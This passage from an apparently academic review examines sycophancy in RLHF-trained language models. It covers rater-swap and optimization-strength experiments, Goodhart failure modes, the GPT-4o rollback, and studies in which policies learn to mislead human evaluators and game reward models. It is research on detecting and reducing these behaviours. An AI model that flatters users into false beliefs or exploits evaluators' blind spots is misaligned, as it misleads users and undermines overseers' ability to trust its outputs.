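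This gives four sets of ratings on the same pairs of replies. The experimenter trains a reward model and a policy on each set and tests the policies on false beliefs that appeared in none of the sets. If ratings from strangers who accept the claim produce as much sycophancy as ratings from authors who accept it, belief explains the bias, and better-informed raters should reduce it. If the authors' ratings produce more, having written the message adds to the bias, perhaps because a correction is embarrassing. People who defend a claim they reject may treat the exercise as a game, so the most trustworthy comparison is between authors and strangers who accept the claim.

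Community Alignment allows a weaker test without new data, because its annotators rated replies to their own prompts and to prompts from the researchers. Comparing each annotator's ratings across the two kinds of prompt removes stable differences between people. The topics would still differ, since people choose what to write about.

### The GPT-4o rollback

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a change of raters in a very widely used product, made without a control group. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that ChatGPT users give to replies. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Users who click these buttons are mostly judging replies to their own messages, so the update gave more influence to ratings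 from the people who wrote the prompts.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small calculation shows how this can happen although neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections one point above agreement, while user feedback scores agreement half a point above corrections. If the primary signal has weight $w$ and user feedback has weight $1-w$, agreement leads by

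$$0.5(1-w)-w=0.5-1.5w.$$

Agreement therefore wins once the primary signal's weight falls below one third.

The episode fits the conjecture about authors but is only weak evidence for it. The same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment. The company had tested the changes individually, but its deployment tests did not measure sycophancy, so they can't show which change was responsible. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That explanation concerns when people give ratings as well as who gives them, since a user may like a reply at once and regret following it a month later.

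The episode also shows the risk of testing a model on the same kind of people whose ratings trained it. Users in a small trial liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but the company relied on the users and released it. The testers' complaints were mainly about tone and style, so they hadn't clearly identified sycophancy either. To isolate the effect of the raters, OpenAI would have to retrain the model twice, once without the thumbs data and once with an equal number of ratings from people who had not written the messages.

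### Raters under strain

The same person may also rate differently under different conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit to test whether sustained stress leads raters to prefer immediate, unconditional validation. It predicts that this preference grows as a rater sees more distressing material. In one illustrative calculation, strain affects 20% of ratings and makes each of them 15 percentage points more likely to favor the validating reply. That raises the validating reply's share from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.12 points.

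The proposal reports no results, and testing its main prediction requires companies' private records of individual raters. Someone without those records could randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral work and have everyone judge the same pairs of responses. The pairs should include responses that comfort distressed users and responses that agree with false beliefs, because strain might make raters favor comfort without making them favor falsehoods.

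### Crossing expertise with noise

No published experiment appears to have trained matched policies on expert and non-expert ratings and then measured sycophancy. MultiPref, a dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), could provide some of the data. It contains 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. A researcher could train one reward model on the expert labels and another on the crowd labels, using the same prompts and replies, but would probably have to add false-belief pairs, as in the label-flipping experiment.

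Swapping the labels would still not separate random error from shared ignorance. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors, can separate them by varying expertise and noise independently. The experimenter first measures each group's random error by showing raters some pairs again a few days later. A rater with a fixed bias makes the same choice again, while a rater who errs at random with probability $q$ contradicts the earlier choice with probability $2q(1-q)$. Contradictions in 18% of pairs imply a random error rate of 10%, and in 37.5%, a rate of 25%. If those are the rates for experts and crowdworkers respectively, randomly flipping about 19% of the expert labels makes the two groups equally noisy.

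The table gives predictions for a case where, on false-belief prompts, crowdworkers choose agreement 60% of the time and experts choose it 30% of the time. The starting model agrees with 30% of false beliefs, and training uses $\lambda=1/3$.

| Raters | No added flips | 20% of labels flipped at random |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Choose agreement 60% of the time; policy agrees 59% | Labels favor agreement 56% of the time; policy agrees 47% |
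| Experts | Choose agreement 30% of the time; policy agrees 3% | Labels favor agreement 38% of the time; policy agrees 9% |

Changing the raters moves the policy's sycophancy rate to the other side of its starting value, which adding noise doesn't do. The effect of expertise should also remain when the policies are compared at equal KL divergence. If crowdworkers differed from experts only in random error, crowd labels and equally noisy expert labels would produce the same policy on average.

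Experts differ from crowdworkers in pay, patience and taste as well as knowledge. Researchers can't randomly assign expertise, so a third group should be a random half of the crowdworkers, given a verified answer to each question. If they still choose the agreeing reply, they prefer support to accuracy. If they choose corrections as often as the experts do, a lack of knowledge probably explains why the other crowdworkers chose differently.

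As before, one model should write both replies in every pair. The replies should also be similar in length and detail, because bare corrections would make agreement look more attractive than it is. When Sharma and colleagues compared their persuasive false replies with one-line corrections such as "I don't think that's right," the Claude 2 reward model preferred the false reply 95% of the time. The prompts should include true beliefs as well as false ones, because a policy trained to please skeptical experts might learn to contradict everyone. The gold labels must come from outside both groups of raters.

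The number of raters matters as much as the number of ratings, because ratings from the same person are correlated. A standard formula from survey statistics, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies to groups of workers, adjusts for this. If each person contributes $n$ ratings with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, a total of $N$ ratings is equivalent to $N/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho=0.1$, 2,000 ratings from 20 experts are equivalent to about 180 independent ratings, while 2,000 from 200 experts are equivalent to about 1,050.

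## Varying how strongly the model is optimized

Changing the raters or adding noise to their ratings changes what the reward model learns. An experimenter can also keep the same reward model and vary how hard training pushes the policy toward high scores. This needs no new ratings, and the competing explanations predict different results. A bias that raters share should raise sycophancy from the first step of training. If the reward model fails only on replies unlike the rated ones, sycophancy should rise late in training.

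### Running the sweep

N in best-of-N, the number of training steps, and the KL penalty $\lambda$ control the strength of optimization. Varying N takes the least compute, because an experimenter who has scored 32 replies to each prompt can calculate the result for every smaller N by averaging over subsets of the 32. For reinforcement learning, the experimenter saves checkpoints during a run and repeats the run with several values of $\lambda$.

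At each setting, the experimenter records the proxy score, the gold score on ordinary prompts and the rate of agreement on false-belief prompts. The agreement rate has to be measured separately because, if only 2% of prompts contain a false belief, a policy can become far more sycophantic while its average gold score rises.

Counting replies that neither agree nor correct also helps, because a policy can collapse in training. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trained a model with a reward designed to reduce sycophancy and set the KL coefficient at 0.2. Lower values made the policy collapse and severely worsened one of the paper's measures of behavior under pressure. A weak KL penalty can therefore worsen a sycophancy score even when the reward is designed to reduce sycophancy.

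The natural horizontal axis is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose quality $X$ and score $M=X+Z$ are normally distributed, with independent error $Z$ and standard deviations $s_X$ and $s_M$. Under the ideal trained policy, their averages rise above the starting level by

$$s_M\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}\quad\text{for the score, and}\quad \frac{s_X^2}{s_M}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}\quad\text{for quality}.$$

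The score and quality both follow straight lines against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and their ratio is the slope formula for regressional Goodhart. For example, if quality has a variance of 1 and the divergence is 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), an error variance of 0.25 gives a score gain of 2.24 and a quality gain of 1.79. An error variance of 1 gives a score gain of 2.83 and a quality gain of 1.41. Under these assumptions, more random error widens the gap between the lines but leaves both straight, so a bend in the gold curve needs another explanation.

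### The curves of Gao and colleagues

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found such a bend. Using GPT-3 models and a large reward model in place of human raters, they measured gold scores at many strengths of optimization. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the starting score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

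The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial rise and $\beta$ the later decline, and their values differ between methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

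The proxy score rises roughly linearly with $d$. They attributed the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart, and the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the rated sample, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$, which is consistent with their failing less on unfamiliar replies.

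This reading is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by varying one kind of error at a time. The gold model labeled every pair without random error, so the reward model's own limited data and capacity must have lowered the initial slope. If larger reward models make smaller random errors, then by the calculation above $\alpha$ should rise with size. In reinforcement learning, however, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, although $\alpha$ did change with size under best-of-N.

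This design leaves out two suspected causes of sycophancy, adversarial strategies and the raters' own errors. The comparison of policy sizes offers a little evidence on whether more capable policies exploit the reward model better. If they did, their gold scores should peak at a lower divergence, but policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. The comparison covers only two sizes of old model, which is too few to settle the question.

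Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the penalty, so a larger penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training earlier. A larger penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on training settings.

A sycophancy experiment should repeat this check by plotting agreement rate against divergence from the starting model for runs with different penalties. If the runs fall on one curve, the penalty only determines where along the curve training ends. If they fall on different curves, two policies equally far from the starting model can differ in sycophancy, so divergence alone can't summarize the strength of optimization.

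### Refreshing the reward model

The two-term formula makes a prediction that an experimenter can test. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and before each round new raters judge the current policy's replies and the developers fit a new reward model. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

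With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.2$ and $d=10$, the score is 5.4 with one round and 8.2 with four. The whole gain comes from the $\beta$ term. The formula must break down for large $k$, because with more than ten rounds it gives a score above $\alpha d$, which would mean that refreshing did more than remove the decline.

New ratings can correct extremal failure but bring in random error again, so refreshing separates the two. If sycophancy rises late in an ordinary run but not in a refreshed run, extremal failure is the better explanation. If it rises in both, the cause could be random error that varies more among agreeing replies, or raters who still prefer the agreeing reply after seeing it.

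The unrefreshed run should receive as many new ratings as the refreshed run, but on replies from the starting model. Otherwise the refreshed run has more ratings in total, which also reduces random error.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of refreshing the proxy, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. In each round, the gold model compared replies to 1,000 instructions, a new 70-million-parameter proxy learned from those comparisons, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against the proxy. After the first round, gold scores collapsed to negative values once divergence exceeded about 200 nats. After the fourth, they stayed positive at high divergence, although some overoptimization remained. Most methods gained little after the third round.

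Pooling the ratings from all rounds worked best, but it gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which is the confound described above. Wolf and colleagues also tried using only the latest round's ratings, which kept the amount of data constant, and this prevented the collapse too. So the source of the rated replies mattered as well as their number, as the extremal explanation predicts.

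The experiment does not confirm the formula itself, because the calculation assumes that each round continues from the last policy, but Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting from the original policy every time. When they continued from the latest policy, it had often already overoptimized and could not recover, and average gold scores in the third and fourth rounds did not rise above zero. Wolf and colleagues also did not measure sycophancy.

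### When a reward pushes toward agreement

Shapira and colleagues provide the theory that connects optimization strength to sycophancy. Let $t=1/\lambda$ be the tilt strength, so a larger $t$ means stronger optimization. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. For one prompt, the ideal trained policy $\pi_t$ changes the rate of agreement by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(A,e^{tr}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{tr}\right]}.$$

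The proof takes one step. Training multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{tr}$ and divides by the average of that factor. Subtracting the starting rate of agreement from the new rate therefore leaves the covariance between agreement and the factor, divided by the factor's average. In the first section's example, 30% of replies agree and each scores one point more than a correction. At $t=1$ the covariance is 0.36 and the average factor is 1.52, so agreement rises by 24 percentage points, from 30% to 54%.

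When optimization is weak, $e^{tr}$ is close to $1+tr$, and the condition reduces to the earlier comparison of average rewards for agreeing and correcting replies. For stronger optimization, Shapira and colleagues prove that the slope of the agreement rate at any $t$ equals the covariance between agreement and reward in the replies of the policy at that $t$. In the ideal case, an experimenter could therefore estimate this covariance from a checkpoint's own replies and use its sign to predict whether a little more training would raise or lower sycophancy.

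Best-of-N follows a similar rule. The agreement rate changes by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than a given reply. This change depends only on how replies rank, not on the size of the reward as in training with a KL penalty.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favor agreement, using factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per prompt with three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

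That percentage is a rough estimate. The generating model had a system instruction to support the user for one group and to be accurate for the other, so the two groups also differed in style. A reward model that scores encouragement or confidence highly would show a gap even if agreement had no effect on its scores. Some prompts also contain no mistake to correct. For example, one of three randomly chosen prompts asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

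Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the measured gap predicts the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a separate Llama 3 model that had gone through SFT but not preference training. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. The replies used to measure the gap came from other models, so the two results did not have to match. However, they used the same reward model to measure the gap and to choose the winners. The test supports the link from reward to behavior, but it doesn't show whether the reward favored agreement because of ignorance, sympathy or raters judging replies to their own messages.

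They also found that a version of the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the SFT version across all prompts. This is weaker evidence because a finished model shows sycophancy at only one level of optimization, and the reward used to train it may not favor agreement on the same prompts.

A more direct test would remove the reward's preference for agreement and repeat the sweep. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) took a step toward this by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect sycophancy and subtracting the probe's score from the reward. Best-of-N with the corrected reward produced less sycophantic replies, as expected when the penalty targets the behavior being measured. Comparing whole curves with and without the correction would be more informative, because it would show whether the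 correction removes the early rise, the late rise or both.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning with the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues tested how sycophancy changes as optimization gets stronger. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of N, for N from 1 to 32. They measured whether the model's answers shifted toward the user's beliefs, whether it repeated the user's mistaken attribution of a poem, and whether its feedback on arguments depended on the user's stake in them. As N grew, the first two kinds of sycophancy became less common.

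If a shared preference for agreement were strong enough to outweigh accuracy, sycophancy would rise from the start, so the result on these two measures counts against such a preference. The reward model could still have been biased. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the selection with the same reward model but inserted a request for truthful replies at the start of the conversation, the selected replies were consistently less sycophantic. The original reward may therefore have given some credit for agreement but more for accuracy.

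During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, the poem errors and the biased feedback both became more common, whereas the poem errors had fallen under best-of-N. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning usually moves much further from the starting model than best-of-32, which moves only 2.5 nats. But the two runs also differed in starting model and training prompts, and Shapira and colleagues proved that the starting model's replies affect the direction of change. Running both methods from one checkpoint on the same prompts would separate these possibilities.

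Much stronger selection still left many falsehoods. Sharma and colleagues instructed the helpful-only model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each of their misconceptions, and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an imaginary perfect judge that always prefers a truthful reply, the figure was about 25%, because sometimes none of the 4,096 replies was truthful. The 50-point difference comes from cases where a truthful reply was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. Selection did reduce sycophancy overall, but far less than it could have.

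### A reversal without unfamiliar replies

A curve that falls and then rises looks like the signature of extremal Goodhart. A simple calculation shows that it need not be. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. Agreeing replies have normally distributed rewards with a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Correcting replies have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the average of $e^{tr}$ is $e^{t\mu+t^2s^2/2}$, so training changes the log-odds of agreement by

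$$-0.2t+\frac{t^2}{2}\left(1^2-0.5^2\right)=-0.2t+0.375t^2.$$

This is negative below $t=0.2/0.375\approx0.53$ and positive above it. Weak optimization reduces agreement because agreeing replies have a lower average reward, while strong optimization increases it because most of the very highest rewards belong to agreeing replies.

| Tilt strength $t$ | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
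| Agreement rate | 30% | 29.4% | 30% | 34% | 56% | 87% |

The initial dip is so small that most experiments would show a flat line followed by a steep rise. Best-of-N shows the reversal more clearly with the same rewards. Agreement falls to 27% at N = 2, then rises to 32% at N = 4, 42% at N = 8 and 69% at N = 32.

We can't tell from the curve's shape why the agreeing replies' rewards have a larger spread. One possibility is random error. If corrections are common in the training data and agreement with falsehoods is rare, the reward model's estimates for agreeing replies will be less precise. Another possibility is extremal failure, in which a few gushing replies, unlike anything the raters saw, get rewards that are far too high. Both put extra agreeing replies at the top of the reward distribution, and the covariance theorem gives the same curve for both.

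The experimenter can separate regressional from extremal Goodhart by fitting a second reward model to a new sample of ratings on the same kinds of replies. If random error caused the high scores, the replies that the first model scored highest should lose much of their lead when the second model scores them. If both models extend the same trend too far, those replies should keep most of their lead. The experimenter also needs gold labels, because some of the spread in scores may reflect real differences in quality.

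Penalizing unfamiliar replies is another way to test the extremal explanation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trained a small predictor to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical replies. The predictor does badly on unusual replies, so its error can measure unfamiliarity. With ordinary best-of-N, true quality rose and then fell as N grew. Subtracting this error from each reply's score kept quality improving. This suggests that unfamiliar replies caused the decline, though such replies may also have noisier scores. Nobody appears to have tried this penalty on a sweep that measures sycophancy.

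Averaging over prompts can also produce the same shape. Suppose agreement starts at 30% on every prompt. Agreeing replies score one point lower than corrections on 65% of prompts and half a point higher on the other 35%. The error in the scores does not differ between replies. At $t=1$ the average agreement rate is 23%, because agreement falls quickly on the larger group. By $t=10$ agreement is close to zero on the larger group and close to 100% on the smaller one, so the average is 34%. On any single prompt, agreement only rises or only falls. Shapira and colleagues measured positive gaps on 30 to 40% of prompts, so this is a realistic danger, and an experimenter should plot the two groups separately.

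The reverse pattern is also possible. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which every agreeing reply receives a modest reward, while a few corrections receive a very large one. If agreeing replies always score 1, and corrections score 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, training increases agreement at tilt strengths below about 0.30 and reduces it at higher strengths. An experimenter who tested only strong optimization would conclude that the reward encourages truthfulness, and would miss that light training makes the model more sycophantic.

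### Rare but enormous errors

The calculations so far assume that very large errors are extremely rare. This assumption fails if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding $s$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $s$ grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can't be relied on in this case, because some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy rewards while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no better than it in true quality.

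For example, suppose the chance that a reply from the starting model has a reward above $s$ is $1/s^3$. The starting model then gives a reply with a reward above 1,000 once in a billion times. A policy that does so once in a hundred times raises the average reward by at least about 10 points, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.15 nats, less than for best-of-2. A policy that gives a reply with a reward above a million once in 100,000 times also raises the average by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the chance were $e^{-s}$ instead, each of these policies would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

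Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite for light-tailed errors. If quality and error are independent, both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. The result depends on independence. In one of their examples, quality is normal with a variance of 1. Replies within one standard deviation of average quality have a random error with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality. If the error were independent of quality, raising the score required to pass would raise the average quality of passing replies indefinitely. In this example, their average quality only approaches one standard deviation above the average of unselected replies. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as the unselected average, but high scores favor the best replies within the noisy range. A score of 6 requires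 either an extremely good reply or an ordinary one with an error of about three standard deviations, and the second is far more common. Unequal random error can therefore limit the benefit of strong selection even without heavy tails or shared bias.

The errors can also be most extreme for the worst replies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that optimization may do unlimited harm if the tail of the error distribution is thickest where quality is lowest. A reward model that occasionally gives huge scores to elaborate defenses of a falsehood would have this pattern of errors.

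Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. A model trained to produce the best of these strings 1% of the time would need a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points. They concluded that the rewards were probably light-tailed, although a stronger search might find worse cases. They suggested that the decline Gao and colleagues saw happened because error and quality depend on each other, but said that OpenAI's reward models might also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

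Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later made the tails heavier by raising the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign (*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*). This preserves the ranking of replies but makes the highest rewards enormous. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the altered rewards and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed, while the proxy score generally kept rising.

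They then replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to replies whose probability has grown by a large factor. The order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's replies. In the example with $1/s^3$, it is about 11.5 for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, so the penalty grows as the policy relies on rarer replies. With orders from 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and then leveled off.

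The result supports the claim that a KL penalty fails when a few rewards are enormous, but the tails may not have been the only cause of the collapse. Raising rewards to the eighth power turns a reward of 2 into 256 but also turns 0.5 into 0.004, so most ordinary differences between replies nearly vanish. Best-of-N would be a useful control because it depends only on how the replies are ranked, which the power doesn't change. Any decline in its gold score must therefore come from errors in the ranking.

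Heavy tails can also arise without such a transformation. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a reward model by finding token sequences that it scores too highly, including meaningless ones. With a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Neither experiment measured sycophancy, and the second policy was not a chatbot. If its output collapsed into nonsense, that would not count as flattery. To connect heavy tails to sycophancy, an experimenter would need to show that replies with extreme rewards agree with false beliefs more often than other replies do.

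### What the shape of a curve can identify

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it improves throughout, improves and then declines, declines and then improves, or declines throughout. Sycophancy can follow the same four patterns with rises and falls swapped. The table lists what each pattern suggests for a single group of prompts whose reward gaps have the same sign.

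| Agreement rate as optimization strengthens | Explanations that fit | Explanations it counts against | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat or falls | Equal random error; a rater bias too small to outweigh accuracy | A large shared bias; agreement treated as a sign of accuracy | Stronger optimization, and the starting rate on each prompt |
| Rises from the start | Shared rater bias; agreement treated as a sign of accuracy; a chance error in one reward model | Extremal failure as the only cause | The gap in several reward models, and raters' choices on the same pairs |
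| Stays flat or falls, then rises | Larger random error in agreeing replies; extremal failure; adversarial selection | A large shared bias as the only cause | New ratings of the policy's replies, and a second reward model's scores |
| Rises, then falls | A few corrections with very high rewards; a broken policy | Any explanation that predicts a steady rise | The share of replies that neither agree nor correct |

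The second row gives the strongest evidence. If sycophancy starts rising while the policy's replies still resemble the rated ones, the rise cannot come from kinds of replies that raters never saw. The first row is the easiest to overinterpret, because sycophancy that rises only under strong optimization looks flat until the sweep reaches that strength.

Varying the strength of optimization can't distinguish the weak reading of adversarial Goodhart, in which training finds an evaluator's blind spots by chance, from the strong reading, in which the model uses information about them. Both can produce the same agreement rate at every strength. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the evaluator or the information the model has about it.

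## Changing the evaluator after training

Suppose a policy has learned to agree with mistaken users, and the reward model used in training scores its replies highly. An experimenter can stop training and score the same replies with other evaluators. If those scores are also high, the replies have some feature that all the evaluators reward. If the replies lose their advantage, the training evaluator had a weakness that the others lack. Gold labels then show whether training improved the replies or only raised their scores.

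### From the training evaluator to gold labels

Let A be the population whose ratings trained the reward model. The experimenter collects replies to the same prompts before and after training, then scores both sets with each evaluator in the table to measure the gain in score after training. Each evaluator shares less with the training reward model than the one above it.

| Evaluator | What it shares with the training reward model | What it implies if the gain disappears here |
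|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to new ratings from A | A's judgments, and the mistakes that similar models make on unfamiliar replies | The policy exploited an error in one fitted model |
| People from A who read the new replies | A's judgments | Reward models fitted to A's ratings misjudge replies of this kind |
| People from a different population, B | Weaknesses common to A and B | The policy exploited a weakness of population A |
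| Gold labels | Nothing, if the labels are sound | The policy exploited a weakness that all the evaluators tested share |

A gain that remains under gold labels is a real improvement.

Usually only part of the gain disappears at each step. Suppose the training reward model's score is $M=X+C+P+I$, where $X$ is true quality, $C$ is an error that all the evaluators make, $P$ is an error peculiar to population A, and $I$ is an error peculiar to one fitted model. If these are independent and normally distributed around zero, a reply with score $m$ has the following expected scores with the other evaluators:

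$$\text{refitted on A: }\frac{V_X+V_C+V_P}{V_M}\,m,\qquad \text{population B: }\frac{V_X+V_C}{V_M}\,m,\qquad \text{gold: }\frac{V_X}{V_M}\,m.$$

Here $V$ stands for variance. If $X$, $C$, $P$ and $I$ have variances of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 2. A reply that the training reward model scores 2 points above average scores 1.8 with the refitted model, 1.5 with population B and 1.0 by gold labels. The losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 points correspond to the errors $I$, $P$ and $C$, respectively.

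A refitted model will score the winners lower even in the mildest case of regressional Goodhart, so some loss is normal. The losses show where the error lies but not how the policy came to exploit it. Evaluators also differ in strictness, and reward models have no common zero point, so the experimenter should compare gains rather than raw scores.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

A refitted reward model is a weak test if it is nearly a copy of the original. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models have in common when they start from the same pretrained model. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

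The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when one of them was used to pick replies by best-of-N, that model scored the replies highest, models from the same pretraining run scored them lower, and models from other runs scored them lower still. These differences persisted in larger models. An experimenter who refits a reward model from the same pretrained model will therefore miss part of the error. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this concern about an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), which trained a policy against a reward model fitted to half of a set of ratings and measured the result with a second reward model fitted to the other half. Both reward models came from the same pretraining data, so the experiment may have understated how far the policy exploited its reward.

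Reward models from separate pretraining runs still shared some errors. In the ratings for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly half with three of the five reward models, and also with the average of all five. The ratings show no sign that people preferred lists. The models had extended some pattern in the data in the same wrong direction. If an experimenter re-scored these replies with another model from the set, much of the gain might remain, and the raters would seem to be at fault. People from population A therefore need to judge the new replies.

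Eisenstein and colleagues used two final evaluators to measure quality, a larger T5 model trained on the same ratings and PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on them. They found more overoptimization with PaLM 2.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) attributes the errors that judges share to related data, architectures and preference signals. Comparing the judges can't reveal these errors, just as comparing raters can't reveal a false belief they all hold.

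### Training on each evaluator and testing on both

Suppose a policy trained on A's ratings produces wrong replies that A accepts 70% of the time and B accepts 45% of the time. A may have a special weakness, or B may be stricter. To find out which, the experimenter trains another policy on B's ratings and has both populations judge both policies. The table gives illustrative false positive rates, the share of wrong replies each population accepts as right.

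| Replies from | A accepts | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 30% |
| Policy trained on A | 70% | 45% |
| Policy trained on B | 50% | 65% |

Let $F_{AB}$ be the false positive rate for the policy trained on A and tested on B, and name the other rates in the same way. The interaction is

$$(F_{AA}-F_{AB})-(F_{BA}-F_{BB})=(70-45)-(50-65)=40\text{ points}.$$

The interaction would not change if B accepted wrong replies from every policy 10 points less often, or if one policy were more persuasive to both populations by the same amount. It measures only how much better each policy is at fooling the population that trained it.

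Comparing the trained policies with the starting model shows how much of the effect transfers to the other population. Training raised the false positive rate by 30 and 35 points (32.5 on average) when the population that gave the ratings evaluated the policy, and by 15 and 10 points (12.5 on average) when the other population did. So 12.5 points of the average rise came from weaknesses that both populations share, and the remaining 20, which is half the interaction, came from weaknesses specific to one. If both policies had raised A's rate to 70% and B's to 60%, the interaction would be zero, and all of the rise would come from shared weaknesses.

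False positive rates can also rise even when no reply has become more convincing. Suppose that of 100 wrong replies, 60 contain obvious errors and 40 contain subtle ones. Evaluators accept 20% of the first group and 70% of the second, so the false positive rate is 40%. If training corrects all the obvious errors and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 70%. The experimenter can avoid this by comparing policies only on questions that both policies got wrong.

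Percentages can also mislead near their limits, because an evaluator that already accepts 90% of wrong replies can rise by at most 10 percentage points. An interaction that appears in percentages but not in log-odds may come from this ceiling.

### From reward models to people

The best-known experiment of this kind with human evaluators is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained policies against automatic rewards, then had people who had contributed no ratings to the training judge answers from before and after it.

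In the question-answering task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One reward model learned from the verdicts of people who judged such arguments without a time limit, and another learned from the votes of Chatbot Arena users. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their evaluators in a pilot study had mostly used a few simple tests to check programs.

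For the final judgments, 35 people experienced in reading and question answering had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They didn't know which model had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (points) | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
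|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
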